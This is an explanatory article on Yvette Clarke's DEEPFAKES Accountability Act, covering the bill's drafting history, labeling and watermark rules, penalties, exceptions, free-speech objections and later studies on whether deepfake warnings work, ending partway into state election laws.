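# Yvette Clarke's DEEPFAKES Accountability Act

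## How deepfakes reached Congress and how the 2019 bill was drafted

The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act is a bill in the United States House of Representatives that would require people who make realistic fakes of others to label and watermark the fakes, with penalties for those who do not. Its full name is the "Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances by Keeping Exploitation Subject ...". Yvette Clarke, a Democrat who represents part of Brooklyn, New York, introduced it in June 2019 as H.R. 3230, in April 2021 as H.R. 2395, and in September 2023 as H.R. 5586. No version got out of committee.

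### Deepfakes and the ways of marking them

A deepfake is realistic video, image or audio, made by technical means, that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". It began as the username of an anonymous Reddit user, Deepfakes, who started the trend in November 2017, according to Knowable Magazine. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, recalled that users of the forum that followed posted fake sex videos of the actresses Gal Gadot and Emma Watson. One user asked whether 30 photographs of an ex-girlfriend would be enough to make one of her.

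The early face-swapping software trained a neural network on many pictures of two people. One shared part of the network reduced any face to a compact description of its expression and angle, and each person had a separate part that redrew their face from that description. A user could run footage of one woman through the shared part, then through the part trained on another woman, to put the second woman's face on the first one's body, frame by frame. The Register (2019) noted that source code, guides and ready-made applications were already circulating by the time Reddit closed the forum. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Knowable Magazine that fake content was not new, but he worried that people without skill could now use tools of Hollywood quality.

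Proposals for marking such files use different methods. A disclosure is a written or spoken statement telling the audience that a recording has been altered. A digital watermark is a signal embedded in the file that software can read but viewers may not notice. Content provenance is information attached or linked to a file that records where it came from and how it changed, so a photographer can use it to show that a picture is genuine as well as to flag a synthetic one. Anyone can crop out a caption, and compression can damage a watermark. Even an intact watermark is useful only to people with software that detects it. Provenance data is often lost when a website processes an upload, and because most ordinary files have none, its absence proves little. It can also reveal who held the camera. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS warned at a later House hearing that governments or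 others could misuse provenance systems for surveillance, Tech Policy Press reported.

### Committees and the First Amendment

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committees that handle its subject. A committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full House, but most bills receive no committee action. A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate and, ordinarily, be signed by the president. Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills expire when it ends. A sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and goes through the whole process.

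A deepfake bill also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. As Citron explained in her testimony, a majority of the justices agreed that speech does not lose protection just because it is false, but all of them accepted that the government may regulate some false statements that cause harm. Defamation, fraud, true threats and incitement to imminent violence therefore remain punishable. A deepfake law is more likely to be upheld the more closely it ties punishment to harm, and Citron wanted any such law to leave parody and satire alone.

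Mandatory labels raise a separate difficulty because they are compelled speech, meaning speech the government orders a person to make. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag, and later rulings applied the principle to statements of fact as well as professions of belief. Courts more readily allow required factual disclosures in advertising, but a private citizen's political video is not an advertisement, so a compulsory label on one needs a stronger justification.

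### From the Sasse bill to the Pelosi video

Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, made the first attempt at a federal law when he introduced the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* on December 21 of that year. The bill defined a deep fake as a recording that a reasonable observer would mistake for an authentic record of someone's actual speech or conduct. It would have made it a crime to create a deep fake with the intent to distribute it and thereby facilitate a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). It would also have been a crime to distribute a recording with the same unlawful purpose, knowing it was a deep fake. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or ten if the fake could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, including elections and foreign relations. The bill exempted activity that the First Amendment protects.

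Hardly anyone noticed Sasse's bill, which he had filed a day before a government shutdown and which expired within two weeks, when that Congress ended. Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) reported experts' doubts about it a month later. Citron feared that the liability for distributors would scare platforms into deleting whatever anyone reported, including legitimate posts. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, had the opposite worry, that prosecutors could almost never prove a platform's "actual knowledge". David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought a federal crime might hamper protected speech such as parody. The bill's text partly addresses Citron's concern, since knowledge without unlawful intent would not have been enough to convict, but nervous platforms might still have deleted legitimate posts. The bill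 placed no requirements, such as labeling, on people who made deepfakes for lawful purposes.

The subject became urgent in May 2019, when a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, spread on Facebook after somebody slowed it down to make her seem drunk. It was not a deepfake as people then used the term. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called it a "cheapfake", a crude manual edit made without AI, and said it drew millions of views within 48 hours (*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). YouTube took the clip down, Facebook labeled it false and slowed its spread, and Twitter left it up.

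In June two British artists, Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, tested Facebook with a fake that did use AI. Their video on Instagram, which Facebook owns, showed Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, boasting that he controlled billions of people's data and crediting "Spectre", a fictional organization. Posters said they wanted to expose how the "digital influence industry" works, according to *After manipulated Zuckerberg, Pelosi videos, lawmakers grasp for 'deepfake' answers* (Ferran and Gallagher, 2019). Facebook declined to remove the video. It was more sophisticated than the crude video that circulated as real footage, but it was a fairly obvious joke, so a clip's technology was a poor guide to the damage it might do.

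### Drafting H.R. 3230

Clarke's office had started work on the bill before either video appeared. MIT Technology Review's *Deepfakes have got Congress panicking. This is what it needs to do*, published the day before the Intelligence Committee's hearing, described the draft as the product of several months of talks with computer scientists, disinformation experts and human rights advocates. One adviser was Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy researcher and constituent of Clarke's who had worked with her since 2015. According to a witness biography published by the U.S. Congress (2022), Nkonde had gone to Clarke with evidence that software for sorting résumés, deciding bail and recognizing faces was biased against Black people, and had helped the office draft the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019.

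Nkonde had the same concern about deepfakes, telling MIT Technology Review that they were much more likely to target women, minorities, LGBT people and the poor than politicians, and that such victims would lack the means to defend their reputations. The obvious way to hold the platforms responsible was to change Section 230, the law that shields them from most liability for what their users post. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019), Nkonde wrote that repealing it would be difficult, so the drafters turned to identity theft law and treated a deepfake rather like the misuse of someone's name or Social Security number. This avoided a fight over Section 230 but made the bill depend mainly on pursuing the maker of a fake, who is often the hardest person to find.

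The draft that MIT Technology Review described placed duties on more groups. Companies and researchers who built deepfake tools would have to add watermarks automatically, social media companies would have to build better detection into their platforms, and makers of malicious fakes would face fines or jail. More than a week after the bill's introduction, the Washington Examiner's *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts* (2019) still listed a detection duty for social media companies. Clarke's own summary in *Deep fakes*, an article for The Hill, mentions no such duty. She wrote that deceptive creators would have to add a watermark and a written disclaimer, that the people they portrayed could sue them, and that a Department of Homeland Security task force would work on detection and share the results with technology companies.

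Clarke gave two reasons for the bill, harm to women and interference in elections. She wrote that she had first learned about deepfakes through the Multicultural Media Caucus, a House group she had helped found, where she saw how people used AI to target Black women and to make revenge porn. Most of the article, though, is about the presidential election, then 17 months away. Her example was the Pelosi video, which she conceded was only a "shallow fake", and she argued that voters deserved to know when someone had altered what they were watching. In a statement quoted in *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos* (Frost, 2019), she named both foreign and domestic interference as targets. A label suits the electoral aim better, because it may stop a voter from believing a false clip. A woman whose face appears in a fake sex video suffers even when every viewer knows it is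 fake, so the right to sue would matter more to her.

Clarke introduced the bill on June 12, 2019. The House sent it to the Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security committees, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019), and by June 28 each had passed it to a subcommittee, where it stayed. Although Clarke had written that deepfakes were not a partisan issue, all 29 of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. The bill stalled even though one of them, Bennie Thompson, chaired Homeland Security.

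### The hearing of June 13, 2019

The House Intelligence Committee met the next morning for the first House hearing devoted to deepfakes. Nobody mentioned H.R. 3230 or Yvette Clarke during the hearing, which lasted more than two hours. Citron credited a "Congresswoman Clark" with seeking money to train police on cyberstalking, but she evidently meant Katherine Clark of Massachusetts. Citron's written testimony cites Sasse's expired bill but not Clarke's, which had been introduced the day before. The committee had no formal part in considering Clarke's bill, although two of its members, André Carson and Raja Krishnamoorthi, are among the sponsors.

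Citron gave the most concrete account of the harm. In April 2018, after the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub published a provocative article, strangers circulated a fake sex video of her, then her home address and the suggestion that she was available for sex. Ayyub received rape threats, could not work and withdrew from online platforms for months. Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the same attack would be a crime in the United States. Citron replied that it probably would not be for the person who started it, because cyberstalking law requires repeated conduct by the same person, and in a mob one member posts the picture while another posts the address. She also warned that once people know deepfakes exist, a wrongdoer caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake, a problem she and the law professor Robert Chesney call the liar's dividend.

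The other witnesses concentrated on scale and speed. David Doermann, who had run the media forensics program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that an analyst with the right hardware could check a single video in 15 or 20 minutes, but that nobody could yet do so across a whole platform. He disliked the word "authentication" because everything online has been modified in some way, if only by cropping or a change of color. Any law that regulates "altered" recordings has to distinguish adding a flower to a picture from replacing a face. Jack Clark, policy director of the AI company OpenAI, expected that only a tiny minority of those who saw the Pelosi video would ever learn that it was doctored.

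Citron said the law had a "modest role" to play. Victims could already sue for defamation or emotional distress, but suits are expensive, and she added in her written testimony that many creators have no money to pay damages. That weakens the case for a new right to sue, at least for the poorer victims Nkonde had in mind. Citron's main proposal was for Congress to amend Section 230 so that platforms keep their immunity only if they moderate content reasonably. That would stop short of repeal, which Nkonde had described as difficult. Clint Watts, a researcher on foreign influence operations, wanted recordings to carry digital signatures showing their date, time and place, a form of provenance data. He opposed removing every synthetic video, citing the satirical newspaper The Onion, which ran a doctored picture of Joe Biden waxing his car at the White House. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat,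 was more alarmed by Citron's view that platforms should have taken down the Pelosi video. He asked what would happen to the same clip if a humor magazine had made it as satire.

Labels came up repeatedly, and Heck asked who should apply them. "I think it would be the creator," Citron said, comparing the idea to the rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. Clarke's bill also put the duty on the creator, though neither of them said so. Heck asked what jurisdiction the United States would have over a creator abroad. "We don't," Citron answered. She suggested that platforms might instead disclose that a video was fake, if they ever became able to detect it.

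## What the 2019 bill would have required

H.R. 3230 would have required the person who makes a deepfake to label it, which is where Citron told the committee the duty belonged. Clarke's office said that week that the duty would not fall on social media platforms, according to Nextgov's *Deepfakes are coming and lawmakers are looking for answers* (2019). The bill also included criminal and civil penalties, a right to sue, obligations for software companies and a federal task force. Jack Langa, in *Deepfakes, Real Consequences* (2021), called it the most expansive federal bill on deepfakes.

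The quotations below are from H.R. 2395, the 2021 version of the bill. *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy* (Lipkowitz 2020) cites the 2019 bill by subsection, and those subsection numbers are the same in the 2021 version. The passages that Lipkowitz and Langa quote from the 2019 bill match the 2021 text almost word for word.

### Which recordings fall under the bill

The labeling duty applies to an "advanced technological false personation record", which the bill defines using two simpler terms, "deep fake" and "material activity".

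The bill defines a "deep fake" as a video, film, sound recording, image or photograph that appears to show real speech or conduct by a person who did not engage in it. Its production must have depended substantially on "technical means" rather than on someone's ability to impersonate the person, so an impressionist's phone call is not a deep fake. A photograph retouched by hand can be one, because the definition does not mention AI. The slowed-down Pelosi video is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that it shows her real speech, because she did speak those words. Clarke, who used the clip as her main example, would presumably have answered that Pelosi did not slur them.

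The bill defines "material activity" as falsified speech, conduct or depiction that causes "perceptible individual or societal harm", or that a reasonable person would recognize as tending to cause it. Its examples range from incitement of violence and financial loss to embarrassment and "misrepresentation". Since every deepfake misrepresents the person in it, the harm requirement would exclude very little.

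The bill defines an "advanced technological false personation record" as a deep fake that a reasonable person would believe accurately shows material activity, made without the consent of the person shown. The reasonable person considers how the recording looks and sounds and "the nature of the distribution channel" where it appears. A recording of a dead person qualifies only if it is also substantially likely to further a crime or to interfere improperly in an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election. Under the bill, courts may not read the word "advanced" as narrowing the term.

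Langa collected real cases that help show what the bill would cover. A malaria campaign released a video of the soccer player David Beckham speaking nine languages, which falls outside the bill if Beckham agreed to it. The company CereProc recreated the speech that President Kennedy was due to give on the day of his assassination. That recording also falls outside the bill, because Kennedy is dead and it furthers no crime or interference. A French charity's video of Donald Trump announcing the end of AIDS is less clear. Trump was alive, so if he had not consented, the bill would cover the video as long as a reasonable viewer might believe it. The charity meant well and included a disclaimer, but the disclaimer would have to meet the bill's detailed rules about what it must look like.

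The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted that lawmakers at the June hearing mentioned doctored photographs, news articles, the spliced historical footage in *Forrest Gump* and the lip-syncing of the pop duo Milli Vanilli. Of these, only the photographs would clearly come under Clarke's bill. News articles are not recordings, film audiences know they are watching fiction, and Milli Vanilli took part in the deception themselves.

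The duty applies to anyone who "produces" such a record intending to distribute it online or knowing that it will end up there. It does not apply to a person who makes one and keeps it on a home computer. It also does not apply to a person who only shares someone else's deepfake, unless that person removes the labels first. Nextgov reported that the penalties applied to people who "create or distribute" unlabeled videos, which was too broad.

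### Labels for each medium

The required labels vary with the type of recording.

| Recording | Embedded watermark | Text on the image | Spoken statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | Yes | Throughout | At least once |
| Silent video | Yes | Throughout | No |
| Photograph | No | Yes | No |
| Audio only | No | No | At the start, then at least once in every further two minutes |

Each written or spoken statement must identify the recording as altered and briefly describe the extent of the alteration. The written statement must appear at the bottom of the picture, legible and unobscured. A two-hour film needs only one spoken statement, at any point, but an hour of audio needs about 30, presumably because a listener who joins late has no caption to read. The drafting is careless in places. For example, the statements on a video with sound must describe it as containing altered "audio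 and visual elements", even if its maker cloned a voice without altering the pictures.

The watermark would have to clearly identify the file as containing altered material. The bill leaves the technical specifications to the Attorney General, who could also require metadata, meaning descriptive information stored inside the file. The Attorney General would have a year from enactment to issue these rules, and the act would also take effect after a year, so producers might learn the specifications on the day they had to start meeting them.

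Some accounts made the watermark requirement sound much stricter than it was. The Washington Examiner reported that the bill required an "irremovable watermark", and *Deepfakes deserve policymakers' attention and better solutions* (2019), a Center for Data Innovation essay that the research blog beSpacific reposted in part, used the same adjective. The word is not in the 2021 text, which requires only an "embedded digital watermark". Langa used that phrase to summarize the 2019 bill. The Attorney General might have demanded a watermark that resists removal, but nothing in the bill obliged him to.

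The bill accounts for people stripping labels by penalizing them, but the penalties may have a gap. They apply to anyone who removes or obscures the "disclosures", a word the bill otherwise uses for captions and spoken statements, not watermarks. Someone who removed only the watermark could argue that the penalties did not apply.

### Prison, civil penalties and damages

Failing to label a deepfake is not always a crime under the bill, although Lipkowitz describes it that way. Prosecutors would have to prove that the maker knew of the violation and that one of four circumstances applied:

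- The recording contains visual sexual content, and the maker intended to humiliate or harass the person shown.
- The maker intended to cause violence, incite armed or diplomatic conflict, or interfere in an official proceeding, including an election, and the recording posed a credible threat of bringing that about.
- The maker was committing a crime related to fraud, false personation or identity theft.
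- The maker was a foreign power or its agent and intended to influence a domestic policy debate, interfere in an election or do something else that a foreign power may not lawfully do.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both. It also applies, in the same four circumstances, to anyone who knowingly removes the disclosures from a deepfake in order to distribute it.

Lipkowitz was only partly right to object that the bill "fails to cover domestic actors" who spread misleading depictions of politicians. An American who intended to interfere in an election would have committed a crime if the recording posed a credible threat of doing so. An American who only wanted to sway a policy debate would not have committed a crime, though a foreign agent with the same aim would have. Lipkowitz also worried about crimes that the list left out, and preferred Sasse's broader formula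 of any crime or tort.

The civil penalty applies much more broadly. Anyone who breaks the labeling rules owes the government up to $150,000 per recording, whatever the motive. The producer must have intended or expected the recording to go online, but the government doesn't have to prove that the producer knew about the rules. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it.

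The person shown can sue separately. Damages are the highest of several amounts. One is the person's actual losses plus the profits that the maker earned from the deepfake. The others are fixed sums per recording, so a victim need not put a price on a damaged reputation:

- $50,000 if the person suffered perceptible harm or faced a tangible risk of it
- $100,000 if, in addition, the recording purported to show "extreme or outrageous conduct"
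- $150,000 if it contained explicit sexual content intended to humiliate or harass

A victim who feared more publicity could ask to file the case under seal. Only living people and organizations affiliated with them could sue, so a dead person's family would have to rely on the government.

All of these remedies apply only if the label is missing. If the maker of a fake sex video watermarks and captions it as the bill requires, the woman in it has no claim under these provisions, however much the video harms her. The bill preserves every other law against such videos and specifies that a label does not make an otherwise illegal recording legal. It would also give every federal prosecutor's office one coordinator to take reports of sexual deepfakes and another for deepfakes by foreign states.

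### Parody and the other exceptions

The Center for Data Innovation approved of the exceptions for satire, fiction and historical reenactment in the deepfake bills of 2019. Clarke's bill exempts recordings that appear in a context where "a reasonable person would not mistake" the false activity for the real thing, and gives parody shows as an example. It also exempts unfinished work, performances without substantial digital changes, new edits of older films and music whose performers consented to the original, and recordings that federal officials make for public safety or national security. A producer may also replace the required statements with more prominent ones.

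These exceptions remove only the duty to add written and spoken statements. A separate rule for the watermark lets the Attorney General exclude whole classes of recordings by regulation. Until that happens, a parody video covered by the bill needs a watermark even though it needs no caption. A deepfake that an intelligence agency makes to deceive an adversary also needs one, which makes it of little use because software could detect that it is fake. Langa describes official deepfakes as exempt from liability, which is probably what the drafters wanted, but the bill's wording doesn't go that far.

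Obvious parody arguably falls outside the bill's definition because no reasonable person would believe it, so it would need neither the watermark nor the caption. But the parody exception would then have no effect, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a law as pointless. The two tests also differ slightly. The definition refers to the look and sound of the recording and the channel where it appears, while the exception refers to context in general, which could include a title, a caption or the poster's reputation.

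The Zuckerberg video falls between them. Langa thought it looked real and its lines were believable, if "suspiciously candid", and Instagram carries plenty of genuine footage. A court could find that the video met the definition but that its setting, an artist's account promoting an art project, made clear that it was a joke. An American artist who posted such a video could leave out the caption but would risk a penalty of up to $150,000 for leaving out the watermark. The drafters may have wanted this result, because a watermark can stay with a clip after somebody reposts it without that context.

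A producer, such as a satirist, could have asked the Attorney General for an advisory opinion before publishing. The Attorney General would have had 30 days to reply and could not have taken action against a producer who relied on the answer in good faith. This protection would not have covered lawsuits by the person depicted. Producers could also have petitioned for a waiver covering a new category of recordings if they could show that compliance would impede lawful activity protected by the First Amendment.

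### Software companies and platforms

The bill places lighter duties on companies that reasonably believe people will use their software to make deepfakes. The software must be able to insert the required watermarks and disclosures, and users must acknowledge their legal obligations. Watermarks were automatic in the draft that MIT Technology Review described, but under the bill a user can leave the feature off. The section includes no penalty for companies that ignore it. It applies to manufacturers in the course of business, so it may not cover hobbyists who share free code.

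The 2021 text assigns detection to a task force in the Department of Homeland Security, which would develop technology to tell deepfakes from genuine recordings and support other agencies doing the same. If the government produced a reliable detector, the president would have to try to make it available to platforms, unless he judged that to be against the national interest, but platforms would not have to use it. The text does not contain the detection duty for social media companies that the Washington Examiner reported, and the newspaper may have relied on descriptions of the draft. The department would also report to Congress every year and include a classified notice about foreign attempts to use deepfakes to interfere in elections and other official proceedings.

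### Identity fraud and impersonation

Two changes to existing criminal law reflect Nkonde's comparison of deepfakes to identity theft. One extends the federal statute on false identity documents to a "false audiovisual identification record", meaning a deepfake that someone uses to act under another person's identity. The 2021 text's definition of this term might never apply, because it joins five conditions with "and" where the drafters must have meant "or". Read literally, it requires a recording to meet all five, including that it furthers a crime, is obscene and amounts to a call to imminent lawless action. The same section separately adds facial features and realistic false imagery to the statute's list of things that identify a person. This addition does not depend on the faulty definition.

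The other change would extend the laws against impersonating particular groups, such as federal officers, foreign diplomats and Red Cross members. These laws would also cover people who make deepfakes of members of those groups, and people who knowingly make a substantial contribution to the production and unlawful use of such deepfakes.

### Deepfakes whose makers are out of reach

The bill would have extended federal criminal jurisdiction overseas whenever the defendant or the person shown was an American citizen or permanent resident. This would have provided some of the jurisdiction over foreign creators that Citron had told Heck the United States lacked. Prosecutors could have brought charges, but they would still have had to get custody of the defendant.

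The bill would have let victims bring an in rem action, a lawsuit against the deepfake itself. The person shown could file in their home district if the court had no power over the maker, or if they had searched diligently and could not find the maker. The search had to include publishing a notice as the court directed. If the case succeeded, the court would declare a "substantial likelihood" that the recording was false and lacked the required labels. It could also order the maker to forfeit profits, though these would be difficult to collect if the maker could not be found. Victims who swore that their main purpose was to restore their reputation would pay no filing fees. They could not rely on the declaration to settle the question of falsity in a later lawsuit.

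### One video, three culprits

Suppose a realistic 40-second video, with sound, shows an American mayor taking a bribe from a construction company. The mayor never took the bribe and did not consent to the video. The bill would have required the video to have a watermark, a caption for all 40 seconds and at least one spoken statement, but it has none of them.

If a local prankster made and posted an unlabeled fake video of the mayor taking a bribe just to annoy him, he would not be committing a crime under the labeling provisions, because none of the four circumstances that make a violation criminal applies. He would still owe the government up to $150,000. The mayor could also sue him for $100,000 if the court considered bribe-taking "extreme or outrageous conduct," $50,000 if it did not, or the mayor's actual losses if they were greater. His total liability could therefore be $250,000 or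 more. He would also face prison if he had timed the video to swing the mayor's reelection and it posed a credible threat of doing so. The bill does not define interfering in an election, so a court would have to decide whether misleading voters is enough.

A fraudster might make the same video to profit from a fall in the construction company's share price. That is securities fraud, so the missing labels could add as much as five years in prison to the sentence for the fraud itself. The civil penalty is the same as the prankster's, but the mayor's claim could be larger. If the trade made $400,000, the mayor could seek that profit plus any actual losses, instead of the fixed sum. The identity-fraud changes would apply only if the fraudster posed as the mayor, for instance on a video call to the city treasurer.

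A foreign agent who posts the video to influence a local election would also face up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the video posed a credible threat to the election, as they would with the prankster. They would have jurisdiction even if the agent never left his own country, because the mayor is a U.S. citizen. The agent would be liable for the same civil penalty and damages, but if he stayed abroad, the mayor would probably have to sue the video itself. After a search for the agent and a published notice, the mayor could obtain a declaration that the bribe very likely never happened. The declaration would not require any website to take the video down.

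## The objections of 2019 and how they have held up

Within weeks of the bill's introduction, critics had raised most of the objections people still make to it. Some doubted it would work, because dishonest people would not label their fakes and labels would not undo the damage. Others thought it would mostly burden satirists and other honest speakers.

### Malicious makers will not comply

The EFF predicted that trolls "will likely just not comply", particularly those outside the United States. Armand Cucciniello III, a former Defense Department strategist, told the Washington Examiner that Congress might as well order burglars to alert homeowners before breaking in. Devin Coldewey, a writer at TechCrunch, also expected malicious makers to ignore the rules. *Congress Wants to Solve Deepfakes by 2020*, published by Future Tense (a partnership of Slate, New America and Arizona State University),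 extended the point to any law against deepfake makers. It argued that foreign powers are beyond the reach of American courts and skilled individuals can stay anonymous, so even a perfectly drafted bill would achieve little without some way of identifying the makers.

Defenders of the bill accepted that few deepfake makers would be caught. Coldewey thought it would still give prosecutors an offense to charge once they caught someone, and give victims a remedy. Adam Dodge, a lawyer who works with victims of technology-related crime, called it a good first step. Lipkowitz added that honest creators would learn what the law allowed.

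This defense is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Fraud and identity theft were already crimes, so the bill would mainly have lengthened sentences for them. But Citron had told the House Intelligence Committee that whoever started an attack like the one on Rana Ayyub would probably not be breaking American law. Under Clarke's bill, the maker of such a video could have gone to prison, though only for leaving off the label. Dodge wanted a law aimed specifically at pornographic deepfakes, which he called "revenge porn 2.0". Virginia already had one. In July 2019 it extended its ban on sharing nude pictures without the subject's permission to digitally altered ones, according to Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes*.

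A labeling law can do little about a hostile foreigner, as a later case shows. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake circulated that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, call it a near miss, because the video was too crude to fool many people. Its maker had no reason to add a label. Clarke's bill would probably not have applied anyway, since it covers conduct overseas only if the maker or the person shown is an American citizen or permanent resident.

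### Labels that vanish or fail to persuade

Even if the maker adds a label, it may not last. Coldewey pointed out that re-encoding a video can destroy its marks, and Lipkowitz called watermarks "easily removable". The bill would have penalized people who stripped the disclosures, but it would not have required platforms to preserve watermarks, look for them or tell users about them. A watermark could therefore survive an upload without viewers knowing about it. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, told Axios that the bills he had seen were "crafted really quickly", without enough thought about the technology.

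In her objection, Citron told Axios that "we believe deepfake sex videos though they are fake" and that "people won't see the watermark." Mary Anne Franks added that proposals aimed at politics would not protect the larger group at risk, women whose faces appear in pornographic deepfakes. Langa cites a 2019 estimate that such videos made up 96% of all deepfakes online.

Viewers cannot see an embedded watermark, but Clarke's bill also required a caption throughout a video, which is much harder to miss. Psychologists have since tested whether people discount a video after reading a warning.

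Clark and Lewandowsky, of the University of Bristol, ran three experiments with videos they made themselves, so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two, American participants watched a 60-second clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. The third experiment, in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answer. The table gives the share who thought the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

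| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, generic warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 175 | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 275 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 223 | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video, many of them even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

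These figures may exaggerate the problem. Carter is not a real person, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have judged him as they would a character in a film, who can be guilty within the story even though the story is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Voters who already know something about a real mayor might find it easier to disregard a video labeled as fake.

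*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a 400-word account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver, and about half of those viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. In both experiments the warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect, compared with viewers who had no warning and heard that the witness was a respected doctor. One explanation is that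 a warning takes away the only suspect without supplying another, so people return to the story they have.

Participants in that study saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video began. Labels on social media are usually less prominent, so Spearing and colleagues expect them to work less well. Clarke's caption would have been on screen for longer, but viewers would have had to read it at the bottom of the picture while watching the video.

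Fuller corrections have had mixed results. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same false stories told in text or audio, with 443 participants. The deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, no measurable change in beliefs or memories remained after participants were debriefed. However, a debriefing explains the whole deception to someone who is paying attention, and a caption does much less. In another experiment, reported in Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), ordinary fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation.

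False labels also do harm. In the second Bristol experiment, some participants saw a genuine recording of the confession with a warning that it was a deepfake. The share who judged Carter guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a false label would help a politician who was really filmed taking a bribe. The generic warning did not persuade people that the video they saw was fake, but it made them less willing to convict on the genuine recording too. Clarke's bill avoids much of this risk because it puts the duty to label on the maker, who knows whether the recording is fake, and not on a platform that has to guess and will sometimes be wrong.

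On this evidence, Citron was too pessimistic about political deepfakes, at least when the label is a clear warning rather than a hidden watermark. None of these experiments used sexual deepfakes, which harm the women they depict even when nobody is fooled.

### Breadth, parody and penalties without harm

The EFF also argued that the bill would restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. Its points hold up unevenly against the text.

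The objection that the bill is too broad is sound. The bill counts misrepresentation as a harm, so even a convincing fake of a senator praising a rival football team might need a watermark and a caption.

The EFF objected that the bill makes it a crime to leave a deepfake unlabeled with intent to "humiliate" the person shown, but never defines the word. Lipkowitz also found that term and "diplomatic conflict" vague. But intent to humiliate matters only when the recording contains sexual content, so someone who made a video to humiliate a senator over a voting record would not be committing that crime, though they could still face a civil penalty for leaving out the label.

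The bill exempts parody from the caption without specifying who has to prove that a video is parody. The EFF feared that this would discourage creators, who might have to justify a joke in court. The bill's definition gives them some protection, because whoever brings the case would normally have to show that a reasonable person would believe the recording. An obvious spoof should fall outside that definition, but a subtle one might not. The EFF argued that satire often works through a moment of confusion, when something seems outrageous but just possible.

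According to the EFF, the bill imposes criminal penalties "without any showing of harm", which the First Amendment generally forbids. The objection is only partly right. The provision on violence and elections requires a credible threat, and the one on fraud requires other criminal conduct, but the provisions on sexual deepfakes and foreign agents require only intent. The civil penalty requires neither intent to harm nor proof that anyone was harmed. It is harder to defend than the prison terms, and it is the penalty an ordinary satirist is most likely to face.

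The EFF found it creepy that the bill exempts federal officials acting for public safety or national security, and Future Tense objected to the same clause. The exemption does not cover watermarks, but the Attorney General could add another that does, so the government would decide how far to exempt itself.

Two law students who wrote about the bill soon afterwards were more optimistic about regulation. Langa opposed an outright ban, citing beneficial uses such as a synthetic voice for a radio host who had lost his own, but thought a carefully limited law was possible. Clarke's bill would not ban deepfakes outright, and it would not apply to the radio host, who consented. Lipkowitz relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which lets public officials recover damages for defamation only if the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. He thought Congress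 could probably prohibit unlabeled deepfakes of candidates if their makers met the same standard of knowledge or recklessness. He also suggested adding a ban on intentionally damaging deepfakes of candidates in the period before an election, unless they carried the bill's disclosures.

### State election laws in court

Several states have passed election laws along those lines, but federal judges have been less receptive than Lipkowitz expected. The leading case concerns AB 2839, a 2024 California law that prohibited "materially deceptive" recordings that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not and were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such a recording could sue. Parody was lawful only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

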